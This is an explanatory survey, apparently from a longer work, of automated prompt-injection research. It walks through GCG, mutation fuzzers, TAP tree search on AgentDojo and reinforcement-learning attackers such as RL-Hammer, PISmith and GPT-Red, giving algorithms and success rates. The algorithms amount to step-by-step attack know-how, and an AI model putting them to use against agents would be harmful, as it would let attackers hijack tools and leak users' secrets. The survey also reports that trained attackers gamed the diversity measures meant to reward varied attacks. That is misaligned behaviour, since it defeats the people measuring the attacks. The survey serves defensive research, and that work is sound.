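GPT-3.5 rated the two models' summaries equal in quality. Across all seven tasks, only two of 23,400 injected inputs succeeded against a Jatmo model, and both used an injection much longer than the reviews around it.

These are excellent results against a weak attacker. The 13 injections were fixed, and Piet and colleagues had chosen the contest ones for their success against GPT-3.5, not against Jatmo. They also counted an attack as successful only if the output was the single word "HACKED", a rule they acknowledge underestimates attacks. When they read the outputs for news summaries, they found four partial successes in 3,900 attempts, including two in which the model printed the word before completing its task.

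Jatmo also needs a separate model for every task, so it can't power a general chatbot. It works well for summarising the shop's reviews, but the shop would have trouble using it to answer shoppers' questions. Those questions change each time, and a model trained to answer them has to respond to some instructions in its input. *DataSentinel* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, notes the drawback of needing a separate model for each task but still describes Jatmo as not vulnerable.

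### The retest with HouYi

In December 2025, Suri and McCrae tested that claim with a modified version of HouYi. They grouped Amazon reviews of beauty products into threes and had GPT-3.5 summarise each group, producing 1,500 training examples. They used these to train three small base models with the Jatmo method. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could already follow instructions, on the same examples.

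There were two goals: to add the word "pwned" to the end of the summary, and to reveal the current date. Each model faced 72 injections per goal:

| Model | Word added | Date revealed | Average | Summary score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Jatmo | 14% | 6% | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 17% | 6% | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, Jatmo | 26% | 24% | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

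Piet and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning an instruction-trained model on one task would not protect it, because it could still interpret instructions for other tasks. The bottom row confirms this, since the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 followed every injection. Developers therefore need access to a base model, but Piet and colleagues complained in 2023 that providers were phasing them out.

The other rows show that Jatmo models are still vulnerable. The percentages are shares of attempts, so by the criterion in the original HouYi study, where one success is enough, all four models would count as vulnerable. Suri and McCrae noticed that the base models still responded to imperative words such as "append", which they attributed to tutorials in the pretraining data. Injections in other languages also sometimes worked, and words associated with programming could make a model abandon the reviews and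 write code. If Suri and McCrae are right about pretraining, Jatmo's premise is only partly true, since a base model has been trained on many instructions before fine-tuning.

Suri and McCrae describe their version of HouYi as genetic, but they replaced its automatic mutation with variants that they produced manually with ChatGPT and combined systematically with frameworks and separators. This is closer to a fixed list than to a search that adapts to each model, so an attacker who ran an adaptive search might do even better.

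Their scoring could also have produced false successes. They replaced the judge model with simple text checks, which counted a response as revealing the date if it contained something like a date or a phrase such as "current date". The checks might therefore have counted an attack as successful when a weak summariser had merely copied part of the injection.

The last column of the table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a reference summary. The models rank in the same order by this score as by vulnerability, so the more resistant a model was, the worse its summaries were. Suri and McCrae see a trade-off, in which models that follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better.

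Another possible explanation is that the weaker models failed to carry out the injections rather than resisting them. A model that can barely summarise three reviews may also fail to add a word at the end when told to. If so, part of Jatmo's apparent security comes from the models' limited ability, and it would shrink as developers moved to better base models. The two Qwen models fit this explanation. They come from one family and had the same training, and the larger one wrote better summaries, but injections succeeded against it more than twice as often. Llama 2 fits less well, because it was the largest of the three Jatmo models but not the most vulnerable.

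The comparison with GPT-3.5 can't show whether Jatmo accounts for the resistance to injections. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so a model fine-tuned from it can match their wording more easily, and 0.88 probably exaggerates its advantage. It also differs from the other three in its developer, its fine-tuning method, and whether it had learned to follow instructions. A better control would have been the chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, fine-tuned on the same reviews. If those had scored about the same on summaries but obeyed far more injections, Jatmo would clearly be responsible for the difference.

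The original experiment is some evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, because its Jatmo models matched GPT-3.5's quality and still resisted nearly every attack. But those models were built on davinci-002, which Suri and McCrae did not include, so the Jatmo models that wrote good summaries were not tested on the 72 injections that broke the others.

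## Search by mutation and by branching trial and error

HouYi's published algorithm works on one injection at a time, and its only feedback is whether that injection succeeded. Later programs keep many candidates, score them, and use their remaining attempts on those that came closest to working. Some mutate existing injections, and others build a tree of revisions and drop the weak branches. Both kinds search for the text most likely to make the target do what the attacker wants.

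### The search as an optimisation problem

Hofer and colleagues put this goal into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, let *a* be the attacker's text and *f* everything the attacker can't change, such as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. *C*(*f*, *a*) is the model's whole input, with *a* placed where the attacker is able to write, for instance inside a product review. If *t* is the output the attacker wants, the best injection for one test case is

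*a*_best = arg max *P*(*t* | *C*(*f*, *a*))

*P* is the probability the model gives to an output, and "arg max" picks the *a* that makes it largest. This suits an attacker who knows what the user will ask. A reviewer doesn't know the next shopper's question, and would do better to collect *k* typical cases and find one text for all of them:

*a*_best = arg max Σ *P*(*t*_*i* | *C*(*f*_*i*, *a*)), summed over *i* = 1 to *k*

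Hofer and colleagues call this second kind of injection task-universal.

An output is a sequence of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, turn this into a loss, a number to make as small as possible:

*J* = −log *P*(*t* | *C*(*f*, *a*))

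Suppose the attacker wants a two-token output, and the model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0. If changing one word of the injection raises the second probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 2.3. The model will still usually write something else, but the attacker now knows that the change helped.

For universal injections, Liu, Yu and colleagues add up the losses over many instructions and pieces of data. Minimising this total can select a different injection than maximising the sum of success probabilities would. For example, one injection might have a 90% chance of success on the first task and 0.1% on the second, while another has 40% on both. The first has the higher expected number of successes, which is the sum of the probabilities (0.901 against 0.8), but the second has a much smaller total loss (1.8 against 7.0) because the logarithm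 in the loss heavily penalises an injection that almost always fails on even one task.

A white-box attacker can reduce the loss with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first developed for jailbreaking:

1. Place some filler tokens next to the payload.
2. Compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would lower the loss.
3. Shortlist the most promising replacements, and measure the actual loss for a random batch of them.
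4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 2.

GCG's output is usually gibberish because its formula doesn't require the text to make sense. Liu, Yu and colleagues added the previous step's gradient to each new gradient to speed up the search. With five training examples and 150 tokens of injected text, their version succeeded about half the time on Llama 2 7B, averaged over several tasks and attacker goals.

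### What a black-box attacker has instead of gradients

An attacker who sees only outputs can't compute the loss or its gradient. The simplest substitute is to check whether the attack worked. However, *Learning to Inject*, a 2026 paper on training attackers, points out that this signal is binary and that randomly sampled suffixes almost never succeed. If a hundred planted reviews all fail, the attacker can't tell which came closest.

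A search program can get a graded score by running the same injection repeatedly and counting the successes, by testing it against many versions of the target, or by asking a judge model to rate the result. In Hofer and colleagues' study, the judge rates the agent's first response from 1 to 10. An agent that ignores the injection gets 1 or 2, one that hesitates and asks for clarification gets 5 or 6, and one that takes the first step towards the attacker's goal gets 9 or 10. The attacker model also reads the response, which shows what the agent objected to or asked about.

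It is less clear how fine the score needs to be. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of judge in a search for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The search succeeded on 86% of requests with a pass/fail judge and 84% with a judge that used a ten-point scale, and both versions used about the same number of queries. The attacker model received the target's replies in both, which may have supplied the detail that a pass/fail score lacks. The judge's accuracy mattered far more: when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, success fell to 4%, because the weaker judge kept marking failed attempts as successes, which ended the search too early.

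Many real attackers would get none of this feedback. A reviewer can read the shop's public summary, but someone who plants text in an email normally can't see what the victim's agent wrote. To use these methods, they would have to build a copy of the agent and run the search on that.

### Mutating injections that people wrote

*Automated Variant Analysis for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023) introduced Maatphor, an early mutation program for defenders. A company that learns of a new injection may block that exact text but miss a slightly different one. Maatphor has GPT-3.5 write a variant of the known injection with the same goal. It tests the variant five times by placing it in a web page and asking an agent to summarise the page or answer a question about it. It then gives GPT-3.5 the share of successes and the best earlier variants, and GPT-3.5 writes the next variant.

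Maatphor scores each run by either searching the output for telltale phrases or comparing it with saved examples of successful and failed attacks. The second method suits goals such as making the agent talk like a pirate, where no single phrase would show whether the attack succeeded.

The seeds Salem and colleagues used never worked on their target. Within 40 rounds, Maatphor found variants with measured success rates of at least 60% for all three goals: misinformation, a fraudulent link and a change of style. But 60% is only three successes in five attempts, and choosing the best of many variants inflates the figure. A variant with a true success rate of 20% has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least three times in five, so about three in fifty such variants would reach 60% by luck. The result for the fraudulent link is more convincing, because several variants succeeded every time.

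That result also depended on the wording of the goal for GPT-3.5. With Maatphor's own description of the goal, variants succeeded at most 20% of the time, and a first hand-written description did no better. A slight rephrasing then raised the success rate to 100%. A search may therefore fail because the goal was badly described rather than because the target is secure.

#### PromptFuzz

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more elaborate procedure borrowed from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The seed prompts came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect an account and try to break into other people's. A defence is text placed before and after the attacker's input, so the attacks are direct injections. The attacker has to make the model reveal a secret code (extraction) or print "Access Granted" (hijacking).

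In the first of PromptFuzz's two stages, GPT-3.5 alters each of 80 seeds in five ways: it expands, shortens or rephrases the seed, combines it with another, or writes something similar. The program tests these variants against 50 practice defences, keeps the 50 seeds whose variants did best, and gives more weight to the kinds of mutation that worked.

The second stage uses most of the budget, on 150 new defences:

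1. Choose a promising seed from the pool, and a type of mutation according to its weight.
2. Show GPT-3.5 three similar examples of successful mutations, and have it write a new variant.
3. Try the variant on the defences one after another.
4. Stop early if it can no longer reach half the success rate of the best variant so far.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it beat at least one defence, and return to step 1.

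The results below are also for attacks on GPT-3.5. GPTFuzz is an earlier jailbreak fuzzer that Yu and colleagues adapted to prompt injection.

| Share of the 150 defences broken | Original seeds | GPTFuzz | PromptFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, by the best single prompt | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Extraction, by any prompt | 75% | 80% | 93% |
| Hijacking, by the best single prompt | 18% | 53% | 75% |
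| Hijacking, by any prompt | 80% | 95% | 99% |

Mutation most improved the number of defences that the best single prompt could break. Together, the human-written seeds could already break most defences, but an attacker would have had to try many of them. PromptFuzz also broke defences that no seed had broken, about 68% of them for extraction and 97% for hijacking.

Early stopping and seed ranking were important. Without either one, the best hijacking prompt broke only about 41% of the defences, although extraction success fell much less. Some of the most successful prompts came from seeds that had rarely worked, so a program that kept only the best seeds at the start could miss those prompts.

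Each search could use up to 150,000 queries, enough to test 1,000 variants against all 150 defences, at a cost of about $30. The program chose its best prompts using the same defences that appear in the table, so the figures don't show how well those prompts would work against other defences. As a better test, the researchers entered ten of the prompts in the live game. In two hours the prompts reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts, but their attack success rate on the leaderboard was 14.1%, far below the laboratory rates.

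### Searching by technique

A program that is rewarded only for success tends to keep reusing whatever worked first. *IterInject* partly does this. It keeps a bank of disguises with running scores and tries the highest-scoring ones first on every new target, though it also writes new disguises based on its failed attempts. Starting with the highest scorers saves attempts, but a model trained on the resulting attacks may remain vulnerable to other kinds.

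AutoPI, presented in November in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), starts from a published taxonomy of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. For each test case, the attacker model writes one injection of each kind. It then revises each failed injection up to three times, using a judge's explanation of why it failed. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 22 for the best of three rival programs.

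With the same 529 attempts per test case, the full AutoPI search broke 42.9% of cases, while a version that only reworked one strong opening injection broke 67.0% but covered only 20 techniques, fewer than the full search. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing whether the attacker was trying to maximise the number of cases broken or the range of techniques covered.

Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was 20 to 50% higher than those of the rival programs. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 test cases, one or two more than its rivals, and its fixed opening injection had already succeeded in 4 by itself.

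### How tree search works

Mehrotra and colleagues' program, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), revises prompts along several branches at once. They designed it for jailbreaking. In each round:

1. The attacker model writes several revisions of every surviving prompt, after reading the earlier attempts on that branch and their scores.
2. The judge discards revisions that no longer ask for what the attacker wants.
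3. The target answers the rest, and the judge scores its answers. A perfect score ends the search.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number called the width, and starts the next round.

The number of revisions per prompt is the branching factor, and the maximum number of rounds is the depth. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts separately against GPT-4 Turbo:

| | Requests answered | Average queries |
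|---|---|---|
| Full program | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic revisions | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

A single chain of revisions can get stuck on a poor idea, and branching gives the program other ideas to return to. Discarding off-topic revisions early saves queries. It may also raise the success rate, because off-topic prompts can otherwise displace better ones among the prompts kept for the next round.

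Chen and colleagues had already used TAP for prompt injection in their tests of StruQ. Because their payload was simple, they could replace the judge with a search for the expected words. Making an agent call the right tool with the right arguments is harder.

### Tree search and gradients on AgentDojo

In 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG on such agents using AgentDojo, a framework for testing agents that run tools over untrusted data (introduced in *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each environment has ordinary user tasks, goals for the attacker, and marked places in emails, files and other data where the attacker's text can go.

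From more than 900 possible combinations, the researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker's goals in each environment, and paired them in every way:

4 environments × 5 user tasks × 4 goals = 80 task pairs

GPT-5 wrote the injections for TAP, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged the responses. The researchers dropped the step that discards off-topic revisions, because they found it didn't help with injection. The search had three starting points, a branching factor of 3, a width of 8 and a depth of 5. The first round can therefore produce nine candidates, of which eight survive, and each of the four later rounds can produce 24:

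9 + 4 × 24 = 105

One search tries at most about a hundred candidates, and often far fewer, because it stops once a candidate scores well enough. A universal search runs each candidate on 18 training pairs, so it could take nearly 1,900 agent runs.

GCG examined many more candidates, about 205,000 in total. It placed 15 adjustable tokens before the payload and 15 after it, and measured 256 replacements in each of 800 steps. The target output was a sentence in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants. Targeting the exact tool call instead worked less well in a smaller test (about 5% against 13%), probably because every character of a tool call has to be correct.

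With four runs of each search and six tests of each injection, the results were:

| | Qwen3-4B, successful runs | GPT-5, successful runs | GPT-5, pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% | about 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | under 1% | not given |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | not given |

GCG can't run on GPT-5, whose weights are secret, so its GPT-5 figures are for injections found on open models. The researchers had no suitable software to run TAP against their third target, Gemma3-4B. TAP was quicker than GCG, taking about 0.6 hours rather than 1.5 to search for one task, and 2.4 hours rather than 21.9 for a universal search.

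The 30% figure is more alarming than it first appears because the four universal searches produced only four pieces of text. Together, they worked at least once on 24 of the 80 pairs. The task-specific searches produced 320 injections, which worked on about half as many pairs.

However, some of the test pairs used tasks from the universal search's training set. None of the training pairs came from the travel environment, where the universal injections never worked on GPT-5. On Qwen3-4B, they worked nearly as well in that environment as on familiar tasks. The four texts may therefore have exploited features of the three training environments that GPT-5 responded to, rather than a general weakness in GPT-5.

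Success rates also differed widely between environments before any search. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no distraction prompt succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the other two. Task-specific TAP raised the rate in Slack to about 67%. An average over all four environments is a poor guide to the risk to one product.

The injections that worked on the two models had little in common. Qwen3-4B often followed an injection that crudely claimed authority on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and the attacks that succeeded against it made the payload look like part of the document or a step in the user's task. When an attack on GPT-5 failed, the agent had often asked the user for more details instead of acting on the injection unsupervised.

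*Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, Hofer's master's thesis from December 2025, covers the same subject. GPT-5 was a leading model at the time of testing, but developers have released several generations of models since.

### How much depends on the attacker model

Surprisingly, TAP did nearly twice as well as GCG, even though only GCG had access to the target model's weights. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. That may be true, but TAP also relied on GPT-5, which was trained on a great deal of text about manipulation and computer security, whereas GCG started from random tokens.

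When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead, the results on Qwen3-4B changed considerably:

| | GPT-5 as attacker | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 44.6% | 36.6% | 23.0% |
| Universal | 45.2% | 10.7% | 24.1% |

With the weaker attacker model, universal TAP did less than half as well as universal GCG. So black-box search outperforms gradient-based search only if the attacker's model is good enough, and a developer who tests a product with a weak one could badly underestimate the danger.

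Attacker models also sometimes refused to take part. GPT-5-mini sometimes returned a refusal that broke the required format, or put a refusal where the injection should have been. These two kinds of refusal accounted for about 47% of search outcomes in the original set-up, which the researchers reduced to about 23%. Occasionally, GPT-5-mini wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini. Safety training in the attacker model therefore partly protects other people's products, though probably not against an attacker who can choose a model without it.

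The judge also made the search less efficient. It passed every attack that worked, but also many that failed. Only 52% of the attacks it passed on Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29% on GPT-5. This makes the judge lenient, although Hofer and colleagues call its bias conservative. It received only the agent's first response, so it probably gave high scores when an agent started on the attacker's goal but never finished. A false success can end the search with a useless injection, as happened with GPT-3.5 in the jailbreaking test. A more accurate judge might therefore have raised TAP's success rates.

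### What gradients and position contributed

To measure how much the gradient helped GCG, the researchers tested a second version that proposed random tokens but was otherwise the same. On Qwen3-4B, in the Slack and workspace environments, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the gradient version in about 25%. The random version also succeeded at least once on 67% of task pairs, compared with 50% for the gradient version.

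This is good evidence that the gradient was a poor guide to which token to change. Access to the model may still have helped, because the random version chose among its proposals by measuring the loss, which a black-box attacker usually can't do. The gradient might also have done better than random choice in a longer run, and Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weakness to unstable optimisation within a reasonable computing budget.

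The position of the tokens mattered as well. In the workspace environment, with 30 adjustable tokens in every version, the results were:

| Position of the tokens | Successful runs | Pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before the payload and 15 after | about 14% | about 35% |
| All 30 before | about 8% | about 20% |
| All 30 after | about 3% | about 10% |

A "suffix" here comes after the payload, whereas a distraction suffix comes after ordinary-looking input and usually leads into the payload. The prefix is thus closer in position to a distraction prompt, and it was more useful than the suffix when each was used alone. Many attacks in the jailbreaking literature consist only of a suffix, so a program that copies their layout may start at a disadvantage.

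### Whether the injections transfer

An attacker with no access to the target could search on an open model and hope that the result works elsewhere. Hofer and colleagues tried this with GCG. They took 20 task pairs on which the injections had succeeded against Qwen3-4B, and tested the same text on seven other models:

| Model | One-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
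| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections worked fairly often on a Qwen model nearly sixty times the size of the source model, but almost never on models from other companies, apart from a few successes on Gemini. Models in the same family probably share training data and methods, and perhaps the quirks that gibberish exploits. A company that builds on an open model should therefore assume that attackers can develop injections on smaller models from the same family.

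These results are weak evidence about injections in ordinary language, because the researchers didn't run the same test with TAP. Injections of this kind may transfer better. In Mehrotra and colleagues' jailbreaking study, 20 of the 49 prompts that TAP found on the open model Vicuna also worked on GPT-4o, whereas none of GCG's 50 did. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition also wrote injections that transferred well from strong models to weaker ones.

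Access to the target doesn't guarantee success either. *Learning to Inject* describes a test of an evolutionary search in which one language model wrote eight candidates at each step and another scored them. The search succeeded 40% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 35% on Gemma3-4B. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo's banking tasks, its success rate was 13.9%, compared with 36.6% for an attacker trained for the purpose and given the same budget.

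## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning and teams of agents

In a tree search, the weights of the language model that writes the injections stay fixed. Its prompt may describe earlier failures, but the model retains nothing from them once the search ends. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights to make whatever worked more likely. The trained attacker can then write an injection for a new goal on the first try.

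### Learning from success and failure alone

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers also use to train models on mathematics. For prompt injection, each training step goes like this:

1. Give the attacker model a goal, such as getting a home assistant to unlock a door, and have it write a group of candidate injections.
2. Put each candidate where the target will read it, for instance in a tool result, and run the target.
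3. Give the candidate a reward *r* of 1 if the target did what the attacker wanted, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute each candidate's advantage, *A*_*i* = (*r*_*i* − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group.
5. Adjust the weights to make candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This needs only black-box access. If one candidate in a group of eight works, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When only one candidate in a thousand works against the target, about one group in 125 contains a success. Most of the work on trained attackers has gone into getting past this early stage, when most groups contain no success.

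### RL-Hammer and the easy target

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B as an attacker. They took its goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to call. Attackers trained with plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended copy of Llama, but their success rate stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on Llama first and then moving to a harder target also failed, because the attacker had overfitted to Llama.

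Partway through training on Llama, however, the attacker occasionally wrote injections that also worked on the robust target. So the researchers trained on both targets at once, with a reward that gives partial credit:

| Targets broken | Reward |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only the robust one | *α* |
| only the easy one | 1 − *α* |
| neither | 0 |

Here *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. At first nearly all the reward comes from the easy target. As the attacker improves, some of its candidates start to work on the robust target too. Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since the attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else. They rewarded only candidates in a fixed format, because some had become endlessly long.

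Untrained, Llama succeeded at most 3% of the time against any of the commercial models. After training, the program, RL-Hammer, had these attack success rates on 100 new goals:

| Trained against (plus Llama) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
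| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its table shows 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Attacks transferred unevenly between models. No attacker trained without GPT-5 succeeded against it more than 1% of the time, while the attacker trained on GPT-5 did well against GPT-4o. This fits the contest finding that attacks on strong models carry over to weaker ones. The results for the two Claude models don't fit, because attacks trained on the older model worked better against the newer one than attacks trained on the newer model did against the older one.

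An attacker who wants to break a particular robust model therefore probably has to train on it, which takes many queries. With 310 training goals, eight candidates per goal and 40 passes through the data, RL-Hammer would have tested about 99,000 candidates. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice and ban the account.

On AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the user directly asked for the same actions, the agents completed them only 63% and 40% of the time, so many of the failed attacks may have failed because the agents couldn't carry out the actions.

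### A score for near misses

*Learning to Inject* deals with rare rewards differently. Its program, AutoInject, compares each new suffix with the best one so far. GPT-4o-mini reads both, reasons about which is likelier to succeed, and ends with a 1 or a 0. The probability it gives to the 1 becomes a comparison score, so two suffixes that both failed can still earn different rewards. The full reward is

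*R* = *α* · *r*_attack + *β* · *r*_task + *γ* · *r*_comparison

where *r*_attack records whether the attack worked and *r*_task whether the agent also finished the user's task. The weight *γ* changes during training so that the comparison score helps early on without later outweighing real successes.

AutoInject's attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters. It trains separately on each pairing of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with up to 260 tries, so AutoInject is as much a search program as a trained attacker. On the full AgentDojo set, it succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11% on GPT-5-nano. The best hand-written template for each model succeeded in 24%, 20% and 2%. On the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, AutoInject reached 22% and the templates at most 3%, though these figures appear to represent seven cases and one case out of 32.

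Training mattered mainly against the harder target, GPT-5-nano. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing both the training and the comparison score cut the attack's success rate from 37% to 17% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 98% to 91% against GPT-4.1-nano. A small untrained model with 260 tries is nearly sufficient against a weak enough target.

On three of the four commercial models in the main tests, agents completed their users' tasks more often under attack than without it. For GPT-5-nano, the completion rate rose from 80% to 90%. On the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 48% to 42%. The reward favours suffixes that leave the user's task intact, and choosing the best of up to 260 runs probably also inflates the higher completion rates under attack.

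A real attacker usually can't see whether the agent finished its task, so the researchers also trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano and reused them on eight mixed AgentDojo cases. Their suffixes beat RL-Hammer's on four of five models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, theirs succeeded 56% of the time and RL-Hammer's 0%, but the agent completed only 7% of its users' tasks, which a user would surely notice. On GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer did better, 25% to 10%, because it succeeded on the two cases that resembled its training data. Eight cases are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

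### Making the most of rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, kept the simple 0-or-1 reward but changed how the attacker learns from it. They identify two problems with plain GRPO. First, the attacker copies the few candidates that happened to succeed, and its outputs soon look alike. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapses before it finds an attack that works generally. Second, successes have too little influence on training. In the group of eight, the seven failures together influence the update as much as the one success (7 × 0.38 = 2.65), even though a failure gives little information about what would have worked.

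PISmith therefore adds a bonus for entropy, which is largest when successes are rare. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a limit, because otherwise the attacker drifts into random text. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by

1 + (*m* − 1)(*τ* − *r̄*) / *τ*

whenever the group's success rate *r̄* is below a threshold *τ*. Here *m* is the largest multiplier allowed. With *m* at 5, a threshold of 0.5 (chosen here for illustration) and one success in eight, the multiplier is 4, and the success's advantage rises from 2.65 to 10.6.

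Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 question-answering examples. They then tested it against the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign on 13 sets of tasks from PIArena, including summaries and questions about long documents:

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% | not given |
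| PISmith without the extra weight | 57% | not given |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

The entropy bonus did most of the work. TAP, which searched afresh for every test case, managed 11%.

Against GPT-5-nano, PISmith succeeded on 95% of attempts on InjecAgent but only 24% on AgentDojo, where the agent has to pick the right tool from many and fill in every argument correctly. Adding training tasks from another agent benchmark raised the AgentDojo rate to 52%, so the first attacker's narrow training probably explains much of its low rate. Even the 24% may overstate PISmith's ability, because it had trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which by Damianakis and Psounis's count make up 560 of the benchmark's 949 cases. Yin and colleagues tested only small commercial models, so their results are weak evidence about the flagship models of 2026.

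### Attackers that repeat themselves

RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern and use it for every goal. One trained attacker put the same polite sentences before and after each request. Wen and colleagues point out that this template could be reused without the attacker. Training again from a different random start can produce a different pattern, such as a commanding tone, so the method can find several patterns over multiple runs, but not in a single run.

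Rewarding variety directly led the attacker to game the measures. It changed capital letters and swapped a few words when the reward measured differences in wording, and put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection when the reward measured differences in meaning. The attacks still worked at least 97% of the time and scored as highly varied, but a person reading them would have recognized the same trick in each.

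Similarly, one out-of-place word kept appearing in AutoInject's suffixes, and these suffixes compromised up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper discusses how the word originated in the examples that the researchers had put in the attacker's prompt.

Repetitive attacks are a problem for a developer who wants training data, though they matter little to someone who needs only one working attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which a defender trained on extra attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, most of them built on two templates. After this training, an unfamiliar kind of attack succeeded against the defender 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. They also cite Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to faking conversation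 turns, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

### Training attacker and defender together

OpenAI's answer to both rarity and repetition is to make the targets train as well. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve against each other. One round works as follows:

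1. The program picks an ordinary task, a defender, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, usually a tool result. It also picks a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It then submits one final version.
3. Automatic checks reject injections that break the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. A rejected injection earns nothing.
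4. The defender carries on with its task after reading the final injection. The attacker earns a reward if its goal is met, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
5. The program updates both models.

Without the last condition on its reward, the defender could win by refusing to do anything. The attacker also has slightly more information than in an ordinary black-box attack, since it often sees the defender's token probabilities.

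In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. The attacker used crude orders to ignore earlier instructions early on, and only later forged reasoning that looked like the defender's own. Ye and colleagues found the same forged-reasoning attack independently.

When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as RL-Hammer did. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each model instead of relying on one attack that works on all of them.

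OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it spent on reinforcement learning for one of its recent commercial models. On scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human contestants. An ordinary GPT-5.5 given one attempt did roughly as well as the humans. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

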